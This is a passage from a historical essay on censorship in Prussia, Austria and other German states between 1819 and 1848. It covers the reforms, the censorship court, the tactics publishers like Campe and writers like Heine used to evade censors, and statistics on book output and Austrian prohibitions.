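By the 1830s the Berlin board was failing and sometimes did not meet for months. One member, the historian Friedrich von Raumer, asked to leave in 1831 on grounds of conscience, and his letter appeared in the foreign press. The board's president died in 1833, and nobody replaced him. The king had meanwhile appointed two salaried members and told the board to keep track of every political newspaper in the country and every work published outside it. In March 1842 the remaining members reported that they had lost three colleagues to death and illness while appeals and queries were piling up. They hoped that the coming reform would relieve them of their duties.

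Ministers had been discussing reform since about 1833. One group around the crown prince wanted to relax the rules somewhat, and another around Rochow wanted to make them stricter. The crown prince became king as Friedrich Wilhelm IV in 1840, and the changes began the next year.

The first orders, in December 1841, allowed newspapers to discuss real faults in the country and its administration, as long as they did so soberly. In May 1842 the king ended the censorship of pictures. The order, which Heidermann (2005) reproduces in *Preussens kleine Bilderfreiheit*, conceded that this censorship had no basis in law. Any writing on a picture still needed approval, so an artist could freely publish a caricature but not its caption.

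On 4 October 1842 the king exempted works of more than 20 sheets from approval before printing, which brought Prussia into line with the federal minimum after 23 years. The publisher now had to give the printed book to the local police 24 hours before sending it out, and they could stop the delivery and seize the edition. By then the publisher had already paid for the paper and the printing. The police sometimes thought seizure unwise because it drew attention to the book. In Berlin the inspector was August Heinrich Petiscus, a former history teacher who seems to have enjoyed writing short reviews of the books more than checking them. Holtz concludes that this inspection hardly affected what people could read.

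The king finally approved written criteria on 4 February 1843, and a 60-page publication, *Die Censur-Instruction vom 31. Januar 1843*, came out in Leipzig the same year. The interior minister now also sent censors special instructions on particular political topics. Censors had to follow these instructions but could not cite them when they explained a decision, so an author might receive reasons that were not the real ones.

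The rest of the system changed that summer. The interior minister took over from the three ministries. Each of Prussia's 25 administrative districts got its own censor, usually an official of the district government, and the heads of the counties did most of the local work. Censors received a fixed payment and could read during office hours. The state gave censorship its first budget, 26,730 thalers a year, including 14,250 for the provinces. Political unrest did not determine how the money was divided. The ministers proposed 500 thalers for the district censors of the restless Rhine province, the same as for loyal Pomerania, and 1,200 for the province of Saxony.

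### How the censorship court ruled

The king also dissolved the Berlin board and replaced it from July 1843 with a court, the *Ober-Censur-Gericht*. It had at least eight members, mostly men qualified for senior judicial posts, along with a member of the Academy and a Berlin professor. It answered to the justice ministry, not to the interior minister who ran the censorship. A writer, editor or publisher whose text a censor had refused could take the case to the court, whose decision was final. The court also decided whether a publisher lost his licence.

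The court quite often ruled for the complainant. Holtz cites fifteen groups of documents on these conflicts but gives no totals, and she notes that historians still know little about the court's work. Even a high success rate would not show that most refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases were more likely to go to court. The fifteen groups do show that judges independent of the interior ministry found a good number of refusals unjustified, and that the earlier appeals, which had all gone to officials within the censorship system, had offered weaker protection.

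One jurist greeted the court as the start of a new era for the German press, but the interior ministry did not welcome it. Days later the interior minister, Adolf Heinrich von Arnim-Boitzenburg, told all censors that newspapers needed approval to print the court's judgments. Censors could therefore keep readers from learning when the court had overruled them.

The judges were supposed to decide which foreign works booksellers could sell, but they could not read Polish, so they proposed leaving Polish works to the censors. Most of these works went to Józef Czwalina, a schoolteacher in Posen who had been censoring Polish texts for more than twenty years. He soon lost his post as censor, under threat of disciplinary action, as tensions over the local Polish newspaper grew.

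### Austria, Saxony and Hamburg

Austria gave its censors written criteria, which Prussia refused to do. According to *Österreichische Zensurprotokolle aus den Jahren 1810/11*, the police authority in Vienna directed censorship centrally, and an instruction of 14 September 1810 told censors how to treat different kinds of work. It remained in force until 1848. Censors kept some discretion, and critics still accused them of acting arbitrarily.

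The Austrian rules also reached further. Clemens and colleagues report that censors checked playing cards, price labels, inscriptions on houses and gravestones, and engravings on medals. Educated readers, however, could in principle obtain any book.

Austria's reformed censorship rules took effect on 1 February 1848, only six weeks before censorship ended there. A notice from the provincial government in Linz, the k. k. obderennsische Landesregierung, shows that the rules allowed people to ask for the reasons behind a decision.

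Saxony had a reason to censor leniently because Leipzig was the centre of the German book trade. Between 1806 and 1813, booksellers there used their economic weight and their seats on the city's book commission to keep censorship mild, and the authorities rarely prosecuted them. This shows what the trade could achieve while the state was free to set its own policy, but it is not evidence of how censorship worked after the federal press law of 1819. Saxony was not more liberal than Prussia in every respect. When Prussia exempted long books from censorship in October 1842, Saxon newspapers urged their own king to do the same at once, at least provisionally, which implies that Saxony was still censoring them.

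Hamburg, a city republic with a reputation for liberalism, also required approval for periodicals. Protests there eased censorship only temporarily. After the great fire of 1842, the public questioned the senate's competence and again debated abolishing censorship altogether, but the city kept it.

### Baden's press law of 1831

All these states applied the approval rule, well or badly, but Baden, in the south-west, tried to abandon it. Its press law of 28 December 1831 replaced censorship with punishment after publication and took effect on 1 March 1832.

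The Hambach demonstration in May 1832 alarmed the larger governments, and on 5 July, the day it adopted the Ten Articles, the Federal Assembly declared Baden's law incompatible with the federal press law and required the government to suspend it. The grand duke complied on 28 July, less than five months after general pre-censorship had ended in Baden.

The Assembly had a good case on the text alone, because article 3 of the 1819 law ruled out a law like Baden's. Baden's supporters could fairly reply that the Confederation tolerated Bavaria's failure to censor short books. The Confederation probably treated the two states differently because Baden had announced in a law that it would not censor, while Bavaria had quietly failed to do so. Bavaria was also a much larger state. A small government could censor leniently for years if it observed the formalities.

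The stricter members of the Confederation could legally end Baden's experiment before it had produced much evidence either way. This is relevant to the common hope that a more liberal jurisdiction will show others that they can manage without approval rules.

Prussia itself came to accept Baden's position fifteen years later. Holtz attributes the change to the realisation that censorship now hindered the government more than it hindered the opposition. In September 1847 Prussia submitted a draft federal law to the Assembly. The draft's first paragraph would let each state abolish censorship and introduce freedom of the press. The Assembly adopted that paragraph word for word on 3 March 1848.

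## Where did writing go when it could not pass the censor?

Authors could appeal when a censor cut or refused a manuscript, at least in Prussia, but many tried other methods. Some changed the work's length or format, or took it to a printer in a state with milder censorship. Others smuggled finished books past officials, or worded a text so that the censor missed the point.

Most of the well-documented cases combine several of these methods. They come mainly from the 1840s and involve writers famous enough for their letters and police files to survive, so they show how the methods worked but not how often ordinary authors managed to use them.

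### Making a work longer

The federal law exempted books of more than 20 sheets from prior approval, but not periodicals, so the same text could need approval in a journal and not in a thick book.

In 1826 the Berlin journal *Der Gesellschafter* published *Die Harzreise*, the poet Heinrich Heine's account of a journey through the Harz mountains, after the censor had cut it severely. That January Heine had met Julius Campe, who owned the Hamburg firm Hoffmann und Campe and specialised in opposition writing. According to *Smuggling or Stalemate?* (2013), a chapter from a study of literature and censorship in this period, Campe soon agreed to publish a first volume of Heine's *Reisebilder* (Travel Pictures), which included a longer, reworked *Harzreise*. The volume sold very well, and a politically bolder second volume followed in April 1827.

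The detour took a few months and gave readers more than the journal had. But the text also moved from a Berlin journal to a Hamburg publisher, and Heine rewrote it, so the twenty-sheet rule cannot be the only reason readers got more.

Heine and Campe used length more deliberately in 1844, for *Deutschland. Ein Wintermärchen* (Germany: A Winter's Tale), a satirical poem about a journey from Aachen to Hamburg. The poem was short enough to need approval if published on its own, so Campe first published it in *Neue Gedichte*, a volume of more than 20 sheets. *Die Repressalien der Zensur und die juristisch-dichterische Utopie des „freyen Menschenthums“* (Czezior, 2021) describes what happened next, drawing on research by Winfried Woesler.

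Campe submitted the long volume to the Hamburg authorities even though its length should have exempted it. The authorities had just tightened their practice, and he wanted an imprimatur to lower the risk of a later ban. The senate declined to decide and sent him to the censor. Before the matter was settled, Campe supplied the bookshops ahead of the official publication date and quickly had a reprint and a second edition made, about 4,500 copies in all. When a ban came, he could no longer print the book, but he could still deliver finished copies to states that had not yet banned it.

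Campe gave the separate edition of the poem to the censor, Friedrich Lorenz Hoffmann, on 10 September 1844. Hoffmann objected to eight passages covering more than a dozen pages, including almost the whole of the final chapter. Campe complained to Hoffmann's superiors that he was biased, while Heine and a journalist friend called on the censor in person. Four of the eight objections stood. Two long passages were cut or replaced, and sharp wording was softened in two other places. The final chapter survived intact. Woesler considers this outcome unique in the history of Heine's works and probably rare for the period. The separate edition of 2,050 copies was on sale by early October, almost as soon as the thick volume.

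Publishing the poem put Campe's stock and Heine's freedom at risk. On 12 September, two days after the poem went to the censor, the Prussian king ordered Heine's arrest because he had written for *Vorwärts*, a German émigré paper in Paris. Heine, who was visiting from Paris, could not safely stay in Germany much longer. Over the following months several states banned the poem at Prussia's urging. Czezior assumes that most copies had reached readers by then.

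The poet Georg Herwegh put the sheet limit into the title of a book, *Einundzwanzig Bogen aus der Schweiz* (Twenty-One Sheets from Switzerland), after Prussia banned his periodical. He had fled to Switzerland from the army of Württemberg, and in 1842 he toured Germany to promote the periodical he planned to edit, *Der Deutsche Bote aus der Schweiz* (The German Messenger from Switzerland). Büttner (2005), in *Friedrich Wilhelm IV. im Blickpunkt zeitkritischer Vormärzliteratur*, found that officials in Berlin had decided by September to prevent its circulation under all circumstances. Prussia banned it before the first issue appeared. Herwegh, whom the king had received in Berlin, wrote the king a contemptuous letter. The *Leipziger Allgemeine Zeitung* printed it, and Prussia expelled Herwegh and banned the newspaper.

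In 1843 Herwegh published the contributions he had collected in a book, *Einundzwanzig Bogen aus der Schweiz* (Twenty-One Sheets from Switzerland). It has 336 pages, exactly 21 octavo sheets. The printers worked in Zurich and Winterthur, outside the German Confederation, so they needed no German state's consent. Booksellers and policemen could see from the title that the book was too long to fall under the 1832 restriction on distributing short imported works.

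Prussia banned the book at once anyway. The canton of Zurich also prosecuted the owners of the press for an offence against religion, over this book and one other. The owners published their side of the case in *Politische Processe im Kanton Zürich* (1844). Herwegh's essays had come out within months, but in a single volume instead of the periodical he had planned, which could have followed events.

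Publishers who avoided the censor by printing long books had to pay for at least 21 sheets of paper and printing before they knew whether a government would ban the book. Buyers presumably paid more too. Long books therefore worked best for reaching prosperous readers, who worried the authorities least.

### Printing in a milder state

An Austrian subject could not legally print anything abroad unless Austria's own censors had approved it. Chvojka reports in *Buchhändler und Bücherschmuggel* that most Austrian poets and scholars published their works in other German states anyway. Many of the political works went to Campe in Hamburg or to publishers in Leipzig.

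In 1831 the Hamburg publisher Julius Campe brought out *Spaziergänge eines Wiener Poeten* (Walks of a Viennese Poet) without the author's name and noticed that political books sold well in Austria. His greatest success of this kind was *Oesterreich und dessen Zukunft* (Austria and Its Future), published anonymously in 1843 and written by Viktor von Andrian-Werburg. Campe told Heine that he had sold 6,000 copies in under three months. The Austrian police sent a commissioner to Hamburg incognito to find out who had written it, but Campe did not reveal the name (Liedtke, 2011, *Julius Campe und das „österreichische System“*).

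A publisher abroad risked confiscated stock and lost sales, but an author who still lived at home faced the greater risk of prosecution. At the end of 1844 the Austrian police discovered that Count Ferdinand Schirnding of Prague had written most of the anti-Austrian pamphlets published by Philipp Reclam in Leipzig, some of them with other Prague writers. He confessed to more than a dozen works and escaped prosecution only because he was ill.

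Austria could do little to the publishers directly, so it put pressure on their governments. In 1845 it caught two Leipzig publishers, Otto Wigand and Gustav Mayer, sending banned books into Austria under false title pages. Metternich asked Saxony to punish them, and it fined them 10 thalers. Furious, he concluded that foreign governments had no legal protection against the Leipzig book trade. He was exaggerating, since Saxony later tried to seize a Hungarian political pamphlet published in Leipzig and, according to its publisher, banned the printing of all Hungarian works there after Austria complained.

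This route could also lead from a newspaper to a book, as it did for Ferdinand Freiligrath, a popular poet with a pension from the Prussian king. Late in 1843 a censor in Cologne suppressed a poem he had offered to the *Kölnische Zeitung*. The next year he gave up the pension and published a volume of political verse, *Ein Glaubensbekenntnis* (A Confession of Faith), with a firm in Mainz, in the grand duchy of Hesse. Austria banned and seized it at the request of the Prussian envoy. It still reached nine editions by 1846 and made Freiligrath one of the few poets who could make a living from their work. But he could no longer live in Prussia, and he went to Brussels.

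### German presses in Switzerland, Strasbourg and Paris

Müller (2005), in *Exilliteraten, Exilverlage, Exilpublizistik*, counts about a dozen printers and publishers in Switzerland who produced works by political refugees at some point between 1840 and 1848. Most worked in the German-speaking north, close to the border, and all were in cantons whose liberal constitutions guaranteed a free press. The literary scholar Rippmann describes the Zurich area as a gathering place for German emigrants and refugees.

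The best known of these presses was the Literarisches Comptoir in Zurich and Winterthur, the publisher of Herwegh's twenty-one sheets. Its founders set it up under Julius Fröbel to publish the first volume of Herwegh's poems, which came out in 1841. Fröbel wrote that its purpose was to spread writings driven out by censorship and so encourage political life in Germany. It also published Karl Marx's essay attacking Prussia's new censorship instructions. He had written it early in 1842, soon after the government announced them, but could not publish it in Germany. By the time it appeared in 1843, the king had replaced the instructions. The delay barely weakened the argument, but the essay came too late to influence the public's first judgement of the reform.

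Müller gives the most detailed evidence for a small press in Herisau, in the canton of Appenzell Ausserrhoden. Johann Michael Schläpfer, a 22-year-old printer, founded it in 1844. The press attracted little attention until the summer of 1846, when he bought the rights to two refugees' works from another exile press. They were Freiligrath's revolutionary poems *Ça ira* and a book by Karl Heinzen, a radical journalist whom the German police also wanted.

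In November 1846 customs officers at Konstanz seized 2,000 copies of *Der deutsche Tribun*, an anonymous pamphlet by Heinzen. Württemberg complained twice to the canton of the printer Schläpfer. When cantonal police questioned him, he admitted printing three of the four works at issue but denied printing the *Tribun*. The cantonal government found that he had abused press freedom and disturbed good relations with the German states. It also thought that no sensible person could expect such writings to cause a revolution, and that it was cowardly to try from the safety of a foreign country. The canton's parliament summoned him to answer for what he had done.

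On 18 February 1847 the Federal Assembly, prompted by Prussia, called on its members to stop the distribution of everything Schläpfer's firm published. He changed the firm's name, and the Assembly extended the ban to the new one. Schläpfer told booksellers that he would carry on, and he did so for some years after the other Swiss publishers gave up this trade in 1848. But seizures and closer border checks made the business steadily harder. In April 1853 the Leipzig police confiscated about 13,000 of his publications, and he turned to local newspapers and books, which made him a good deal more money.

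Approval before printing had ended five years earlier, so Schläpfer's final loss came from post-censorship. The earlier seizures show that a press abroad could escape the German censor but still had to get its whole edition across a guarded border, where it could lose thousands of copies in one thorough search.

Switzerland was not a dependable refuge either. In 1843 conservatives became dominant in several cantons, and attacks on German governments became harder to publish there. Zurich arrested the early communist writer Wilhelm Weitling and confiscated his writings. Marx and Arnold Ruge, another editor whose journal the authorities had suppressed, published the *Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher* in Paris instead, in February 1844.

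*Vorwärts*, the paper that got Heine into trouble, also came from Paris. According to its masthead of 12 October 1844, people in Germany could subscribe at any bookshop. That was an advertisement, and subscribing in Prussia would hardly have been so easy. Strasbourg was closer to Germany. In 1835 the Vienna police took precautions against smuggling by three booksellers there, Silbermann, Schüler and Schmidt, and Chvojka lists them among the firms that later sent many pamphlets into Austria.

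For authors, publishing abroad often meant living abroad. Freiligrath moved from Brussels to Switzerland in March 1845 with his pregnant wife. He had no valid passport and lacked the papers that the canton of St Gallen required, and within months the family moved again, to a village outside Zurich. In a letter quoted by the literary scholar Eke, Heine told a fellow author that his voluntary exile was one of the greatest sacrifices he had to make for his ideas.

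### Smugglers and booksellers

Austria is the best place to study smuggling because it had the strictest import rules and its police kept good records. A foreign book had to go to the inspection office of the province where the bookseller wanted to sell it. Officials there gave it one of four grades: free sale, sale without advertising, release to selected people for scholarly use, or a complete ban. The book was already in print, so its publisher could not alter the text to get a better grade, as an Austrian author could with a manuscript. Publishers of critical books therefore had little to gain from the legal procedure.

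Publishers had many ways round the censor. Some gave a banned book the title page of a harmless one. Wigand and Mayer sent Eugène Sue's banned novel *The Wandering Jew* into Austria as *Mathilde*, a permitted novel by the same author, and disguised another book as a guide to farming for women. Others declared their books as waste paper or had them sewn into the canvas around a bale of legal ones. The Austrian consul in Leipzig reported that publishers did not advertise or sell a pamphlet anywhere until most of the edition was already inside Austria, so the police read it too late to stop it at the border.

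In January 1847 Campe wrote to a bookseller in Vienna that, for 25 per cent of its value, he could send his entire stock anywhere in the monarchy without interference, because the government employed officials who took bribes. He was boasting, and the figure may have been a guess. A surcharge of that size would have annoyed well-off readers without stopping them, but it would have put the books further out of reach of poorer ones.

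*Bookshops, Forbidden Print, and Urban Political Culture in Central Europe, 1800-1850* (Brophy 2017) argues that the books then reached readers inside the country through bookshops, whose owners passed forbidden works from hand to hand and gave a socially mixed public a place to find them. The Austrian files support the part of this argument about booksellers, recording some in Vienna, Prague and Lemberg who ordered banned works or helped to smuggle them. Slow censors and high import duties gave them a commercial motive, and perhaps a political one too.

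Carl Gustav Heinrich Welsch, a partner in a Viennese bookshop, had several times arranged secret transport for books and manuscripts. He passed messages between Campe and Andrian-Werburg while they prepared the second part of *Oesterreich und dessen Zukunft*. In January 1847 he ordered 50 copies of Heine's new poem *Atta Troll* for Vienna and 25 for his firm's branch in Milan. Andrian-Werburg wrote to Campe in code. He called his book an essay for the "Vienna Agricultural Annals", a journal that did not exist, and asked Campe not to reply through the ordinary booksellers' post, which went through Leipzig and took six weeks.

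In May 1845 Joseph Sedlnitzky, the head of police and censorship in Vienna, ordered that Austrian booksellers who helped with smuggling be punished too. He also had officials hold back all books from the offending Leipzig firms until they had checked every copy, however long that took. Enforcement was milder. When officials proved that the Viennese firm of Schmidt & Leo had smuggled in a banned journal, Sedlnitzky gave it only a severe reprimand. Chvojka concludes that the police uncovered most of the smuggling and false firm names, but usually after the books were in circulation.

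### Did a ban help sales?

Governments also banned everything a publisher produced. Liedtke counts fourteen such bans in the Confederation from 1822 to 1847, starting with Prussia's measure against Brockhaus. Campe's firm was the only one banned twice. On 8 December 1841 Prussia banned all his books, including those that had passed the censor. The Austrian emperor did the same on 24 December 1846, in a ban announced on 4 January 1847 that also covered the Leipzig publishers Mayer and Ernst Keil. Campe had just published another attack on Austrian conditions by Franz Schuselka, an Austrian writer he refused to drop.

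Gustav Remmelmann, a bookseller in Vienna, advised Campe to ask the government for mercy. Campe refused in a letter of 26 January 1847, and kept a copy. Nearly all his books were already forbidden in Austria, he wrote, so a ban on the firm took nothing from him. He argued that it would even help him, because nothing attracted readers like a vehement ban, and all Germany would now ask what had caused it and buy the books to find out. Schuselka would become more popular, and publishers would pay him better. Book lovers, he added, now treated the police as reviewers and chose the books they condemned.

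Others in the trade and in government also thought that bans created publicity. When Sedlnitzky proposed banning Campe's firm in 1843, Metternich preferred to obstruct its sales quietly, because a formal ban would attract attention and might not work. Keil sent a Viennese bookseller a revolutionary Hungarian pamphlet and, as proof of its importance, listed on the invoice the measures taken against it, including the imprisonment of its author, Mihály Táncsics. In Vienna the bookseller Jakob Dirnböck printed "Leipzig" and the name of an invented firm on one of his own books so that it would look forbidden.

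But Campe was defending his pride to a colleague who had told him to submit, and the letters he received that month were less cheerful. Welsch warned him on 20 January that the ban had made it "endlessly difficult" to handle his books. Austrian booksellers would not take the new titles unless they carried another firm's name, and otherwise he could expect only confiscation. The *Augsburger Allgemeine Zeitung*, one of the main German newspapers, was refusing his advertisements.

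Campe took the advice. He printed the Austrian copies of *Atta Troll* and of Andrian-Werburg's second part under the name of Ludwig Giese, a made-up publisher with his wife's maiden name. In 1833 he had similarly sold Ludwig Börne's banned letters from Paris as a work of geography published by a firm called Brunet. The Austrian police had discovered the deception by April 1847 and banned Giese as well. The journal *Die Grenzboten* joked that Campe would simply become Liese and then Wiese, and would have sold his books each time before the police caught up.

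Other publishers gave in. Austria had banned everything published by Wigand and Reclam in March 1846. Wigand protested in the newspapers, then privately begged for forgiveness. To get the ban lifted, he publicly withdrew his protest and agreed to destroy a German edition of another of Táncsics's pamphlets. Reclam promised never again to publish anything against the Austrian government. Metternich was inclined to accept, but Sedlnitzky did nothing with the request for eight months and then advised against it. Even Mayer, who had agreed with Campe in January 1847 that they should ignore the Austrian government completely, asked it to lift his ban that autumn.

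Campe was probably right about his own firm, which had a reputation for forbidden books and almost no legal trade in Austria left to lose. For a publisher with a broad list, a ban would keep dozens of harmless titles out of the shops, and the notoriety of one pamphlet could not make up for the lost sales. Authors and smaller firms could not count on gaining from notoriety at all.

### Satire, travel books, almanacs and pictures

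Some writers switched to other genres. A travel book gave a writer a reason to mention whatever he passed on the way, and Heine used his journeys to discuss politics. In the *Wintermärchen*, Prussian customs officers search the traveller's shirts and handkerchiefs for forbidden books, while he reflects that he carries his contraband in his head. A newspaper article making the same complaint would have had to pass a censor that evening. But the form gave only limited protection. Hoffmann still objected to large parts of the poem, and from 1831 until Heine's death Prussia banned all but two of his books.

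Almanacs and calendars reached people who did not read political books. Heinrich Hoff, a democratic publisher in Baden, used them and popular magazines to explain freedom and political representation in simple terms. Brophy (2024), describing his book *Print Markets and Political Dissent in Central Europe*, writes that Hoff could afford to take risks on illegal pamphlets because he also sold newspapers, novels, history and science. Baden's government imprisoned Hoff during the revolution of 1848, and he died penniless in New York in 1852.

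Literary almanacs also printed political poems, but publishing in them could reveal an author's identity. The Austrian count Anton Alexander von Auersperg, who wrote the *Spaziergänge*, published further verse under the name Anastasius Grün, some of it in a Leipzig almanac for 1836. Those poems led Sedlnitzky to investigate, and he identified the count.

After Prussia stopped censoring pictures in May 1842, they seemed to be the freest outlet. Political caricatures soon appeared in Berlin, Königsberg, Breslau and Cologne, many of them about censorship. One showed cheerful young men carrying the last censor to his grave. But the police could still forbid a shop to display a print, or seize the stock, and the publisher bore the whole loss. Heidermann explains that publishers therefore preferred small, cheap lithographs in short runs. They had to choose subjects more carefully when a print cost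 more to make.

Artists learned which subjects the police would tolerate. A recognisable picture of the king usually led to a ban, even if it showed him from behind. Many prints showed the minister of culture, Eichhorn, as a squirrel, which is what his name means. When an artist drew a meeting of ministers with the heads of sheep, oxen and dogs, the police did nothing because they could not identify anybody.

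The police found this work difficult, and the courts gave them little help. A court in Königsberg twice declined to open proceedings against a caricaturist. Forbidding display was the easiest measure, and probably a damaging one, because a print in a shop window could amuse passers-by who would never have bought it. The king ended the experiment on 3 February 1843, after about eight months, by requiring police approval for every caricature. His officials took some weeks to send detailed instructions, which gave publishers a short reprieve. Two well-known prints that mocked the change had to appear outside Prussia, one in Hamburg.

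### Hints, dashes and self-censorship

An author could also disguise a work's meaning. Heinrich Hoffmann von Fallersleben, a professor in Breslau, called his political poems *Unpolitische Lieder* (Unpolitical Songs). One of them suggested that if kings ruled by God's grace, God could pay for their upkeep. But the government suspended him in 1842 for spreading hostile opinions of the ruler and existing conditions, and dismissed him without pay from the start of 1843.

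Hints could also be too well hidden. After Prussia again required approval for caricatures, the artist Richard Seel wanted to mock the new rules without breaking them. He drew the German Michel, a figure who stood for the ordinary German, as a butcher in China who made and displayed sausages. The sausages stood for caricatures and the butcher's for a print shop. Heidermann says that people today can hardly understand the drawing. Readers in 1843 who had followed the dispute over the rules had a better chance, but others would have missed the satire.

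Heine made a joke of the censor's cuts in *Ideen. Das Buch Le Grand*, published in 1827 in the second volume of *Reisebilder*. One chapter consists of rows of dashes and four words, "The German censors" and, further down, "blockheads". The dashes reminded readers in Prussia of the cuts that publishers there had to hide, but they could not restore any text that a censor had removed.

Some writers censored their own work before any official saw it. Heine wrote in the preface to the separate edition of the *Wintermärchen* that he had already softened the poem in Paris, removing what seemed unsuited to the German climate, before his publisher and the censor asked for more changes. Czezior writes that an author who knew the system read his own draft as its first censor, and might in time stop having thoughts that would cause trouble. She considers this the worst long-term effect of censorship.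 Heine makes a similar point in the poem, where a fellow traveller praises the customs union for giving Germany outward unity and the censors for giving it unity of thought.

Self-censorship required no staff and cost the authorities nothing. Writers did the work themselves, and readers did not know what they had lost. Woesler could reconstruct the four changes Hoffmann obtained because the negotiation left documents. The changes Heine made at his desk in Paris did not pass through any office, and most writers did not mention theirs in a preface.

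## How much did the approval rule stop?

The Hamburg bookseller Friedrich Perthes claimed that Germany had always had complete press freedom in practice, because every book had been printed and circulated. This is an early version of the claim that censorship only moves publication elsewhere. Fischer (2007), in *Immer schon die vollständigste Preßfreiheit?*, tests it against the eighteenth century and finds a good deal of support. In 1737 Württemberg set a fine of 100 reichsthalers for printing uncensored work, but by 1787 it had imposed the fine only once. One historian could name only four booksellers punished in Saxony, all before 1740. When the publisher Friedrich Nicolai took a manuscript to a Berlin censor in 1759, the censor was surprised because nobody had brought him anything for a long time.

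Fischer attributes this leniency largely to money. The book trade earned more for its home state as the century went on, and the economist Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi warned that authors and booksellers would take their printing elsewhere if a state censored too strictly. Perthes was therefore roughly right about governments that valued the income and had little to fear from their neighbours. The press law of 1819 gave governments more to fear from their neighbours by making each state liable to the others. *Solche Bücher lässt du drucken?* (Liedtke 2011) quotes a letter from the publisher Julius Campe, who reported that by January 1833 Württemberg had imprisoned a writer named Seybold for six months and his publisher for three.

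### Four times as many titles

The best evidence for Perthes's view after 1819 is the growth of the book trade. Liedtke reports about 2,500 new titles in 1814, over 5,000 in 1827, nearly 8,000 in 1840 and 11,086 in 1846. Germany had about 500 booksellers in 1820 and nearly 1,500 in 1840. Liedtke finds it paradoxical that a trade under such strict official control grew faster than almost any other.

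The yearly figures are rough. Bachleitner (2022), in *Censorship of Literature in Austria 1751–1848*, takes his from the catalogue of the Leipzig book fair, which listed 5,106 titles for 1827 and 11,151 for 1840. The 1840 count is over 3,000 higher than Liedtke's. The catalogue reached 14,039 titles in 1843 and then shrank by a quarter within three years. In both series, though, output at least doubled while the press law was in force.

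Machines explain much of this growth. In the early 1820s German printers began using steam presses, which semi-skilled workers could run. A papermaking machine produced 600 to 1,000 pounds of paper a day, compared with 60 to 100 for a craftsman working by hand. Until 1829 no more than 17 new printing houses opened in an average year, but 59 opened in 1840. Readership was growing too. Holtz points to rising literacy, a growing appetite for light fiction, and the lending libraries, of which Germany had some 1,500 to 2,000 by the middle of the century. Prussia's own reforms had encouraged the growth by opening the book trade to new firms and improving the schools.

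These causes would have raised output even without censorship, and nobody knows by how much. The totals also mix hymnals and school grammars with political writing. Until October 1842 Prussia required approval for every book, so the growth in Prussian titles was mostly growth in titles that a censor had passed. The figures show that approval did not cripple the book trade as a business, but they are not evidence that refused pamphlets were published elsewhere.

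The growth of publishing probably weakened censorship more than censorship slowed that growth. Holtz suggests that royal orders and a few officials working in their spare time might have been enough to censor what was published in the eighteenth century. Prussia kept relying on them until 1843, when the trade was several times larger.

### What Austria's lists record

Austria's censors listed what they prohibited, and Bachleitner and his colleagues have turned the lists into a database. For 1821 to February 1848, it contains 33,077 prohibitions, 26,801 of printed works, mainly imports, and 6,276 of manuscripts intended for printing in Austria. The yearly number of prohibitions rose from 323 in 1818 to 1,140 in 1822, while the number of German titles in the fair catalogue grew by only about 12 per cent. Austria had pushed for the Carlsbad Decrees, so this jump probably reflects what its own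 government wanted more than what the federal law required.

For four years after 1820 Bachleitner also counts approvals, which makes it possible to see what usually happened to a work.

| Year | Printed works approved | Printed works banned or restricted | Manuscripts approved unchanged | Manuscripts approved with changes | Manuscripts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823 | 2,930 | 698 | 2,641 | 445 | 205 |
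| 1830 | 6,083 | 979 | 4,480 | 628 | 305 |
| 1835 | 7,818 | 928 | 4,166 | 699 | 247 |
| 1840 | 7,820 | 960 | 5,589 | 701 | 164 |

Refusal was the least common outcome for a manuscript. Over the four years the Austrian censors refused 921 manuscripts and approved 2,473 only with cuts or corrections. In 1840 they changed about 11 per cent of manuscripts and refused about 2.5 per cent.

The share of printed works that the censors banned or restricted fell from 19 per cent in 1823 to 11 per cent in 1840. Some of this fall is probably due to a difference in the records, because the approval list for 1823 came from the Vienna office alone, while the later lists also covered the provinces. Between 1830 and 1840, when the lists had the same coverage, the share fell only from 14 to 11 per cent. Under more than half of the prohibitions between 1821 and 1848, selected readers could still obtain the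 work with a permit.

The lists also don't measure political suppression very well. The author with the most entries after 1820 was Paul de Kock, a French writer of frivolous stories, with 73. Heine had 21. Works on politics, law and military affairs made up 2.3 per cent of prohibitions, and novels and stories made up 17 per cent. Periodicals accounted for 27 per cent, up from 5 per cent between 1792 and 1820, but the censors judged each issue separately, and one literary journal from the Leipzig firm Brockhaus appears 88 times.

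An imported book on the list was already in print, and readers elsewhere could buy it. The lists therefore record what Austria kept out of its own legal bookshops, but not how many works never appeared anywhere. Bachleitner notes that prohibitions stayed roughly level from 1822 until the late 1840s while German output rose sharply, and concludes that the censors could not keep up with the market. He is probably right, although the censors had not given up, since prohibitions reached their highest total, 1,698, in 1847.

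### Newspapers

Newspapers could not use most of the ways books avoided approval. Their news would be out of date after three months, and they needed approval whatever their length. In another German state they faced another censor, and from 1832 papers printed abroad needed approval too.

The government lost patience with the *Rheinische Zeitung*, an opposition paper in Cologne that Karl Marx helped to edit. In August 1842 the governor of the Rhine province, Eduard von Schaper, advised against harsh treatment. He wrote that people expected the paper to fail anyway, and that severity would only win it public attention and sympathy. The ministers in Berlin disagreed, and the government closed the paper from 1 April 1843. They also blamed the head of the Cologne district, Karl von Gerlach, for being too lenient, and transferred him to Erfurt. The interior minister complained that fear of "so-called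 public opinion" had paralysed Gerlach.

Marx moved to Paris and published a journal there in February 1844. His work was displaced, but the journal hardly replaced what his readers in Cologne had lost ten months earlier, a daily paper that discussed their own province. A few of them may have got hold of the journal, which lasted for a single double issue.

Opposition papers were not usually closed, however. The *Königsberger Zeitung* had been a loyal local paper with few readers outside its province. A censor read every issue, yet from 1841 it became the second most important opposition paper in Prussia, according to the research Holtz cites. It had a sympathetic censor for much of that time, and from December 1841 it could appeal to the king's new rules allowing sober criticism. In 1842 its owner reprinted its leading articles in three booklets to reach more readers. That summer censors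 refused two articles, and the king settled the dispute by writing to their authors himself. The government then secretly helped set up a conservative rival in the same city. The *Königsberger Zeitung* was still appearing in 1850.

So the attitude of a newspaper's censor could matter more than any way around the approval rule. Where the censor was strict, as in Berlin, newspapers had no alternative.

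A petition from Berlin's booksellers and printers on 14 March 1848 supports this reading. By then the Federal Assembly had let each state abolish censorship, and some had done so. The petitioners told the king that a delay of even days would put their trade in the greatest danger. Authors could now reach an uncensored printer in "one step", and Berlin readers could have uncensored newspapers from other states within hours. The petitioners had a business interest in exaggerating, but they could not have made this argument a month earlier, when every state was still bound to censor its newspapers.

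The approval rule shut down some newspapers, delayed or toned down others, and left room for opposition mainly where an official allowed it. For newspapers, censorship did more than move publication elsewhere.

### Pamphlets

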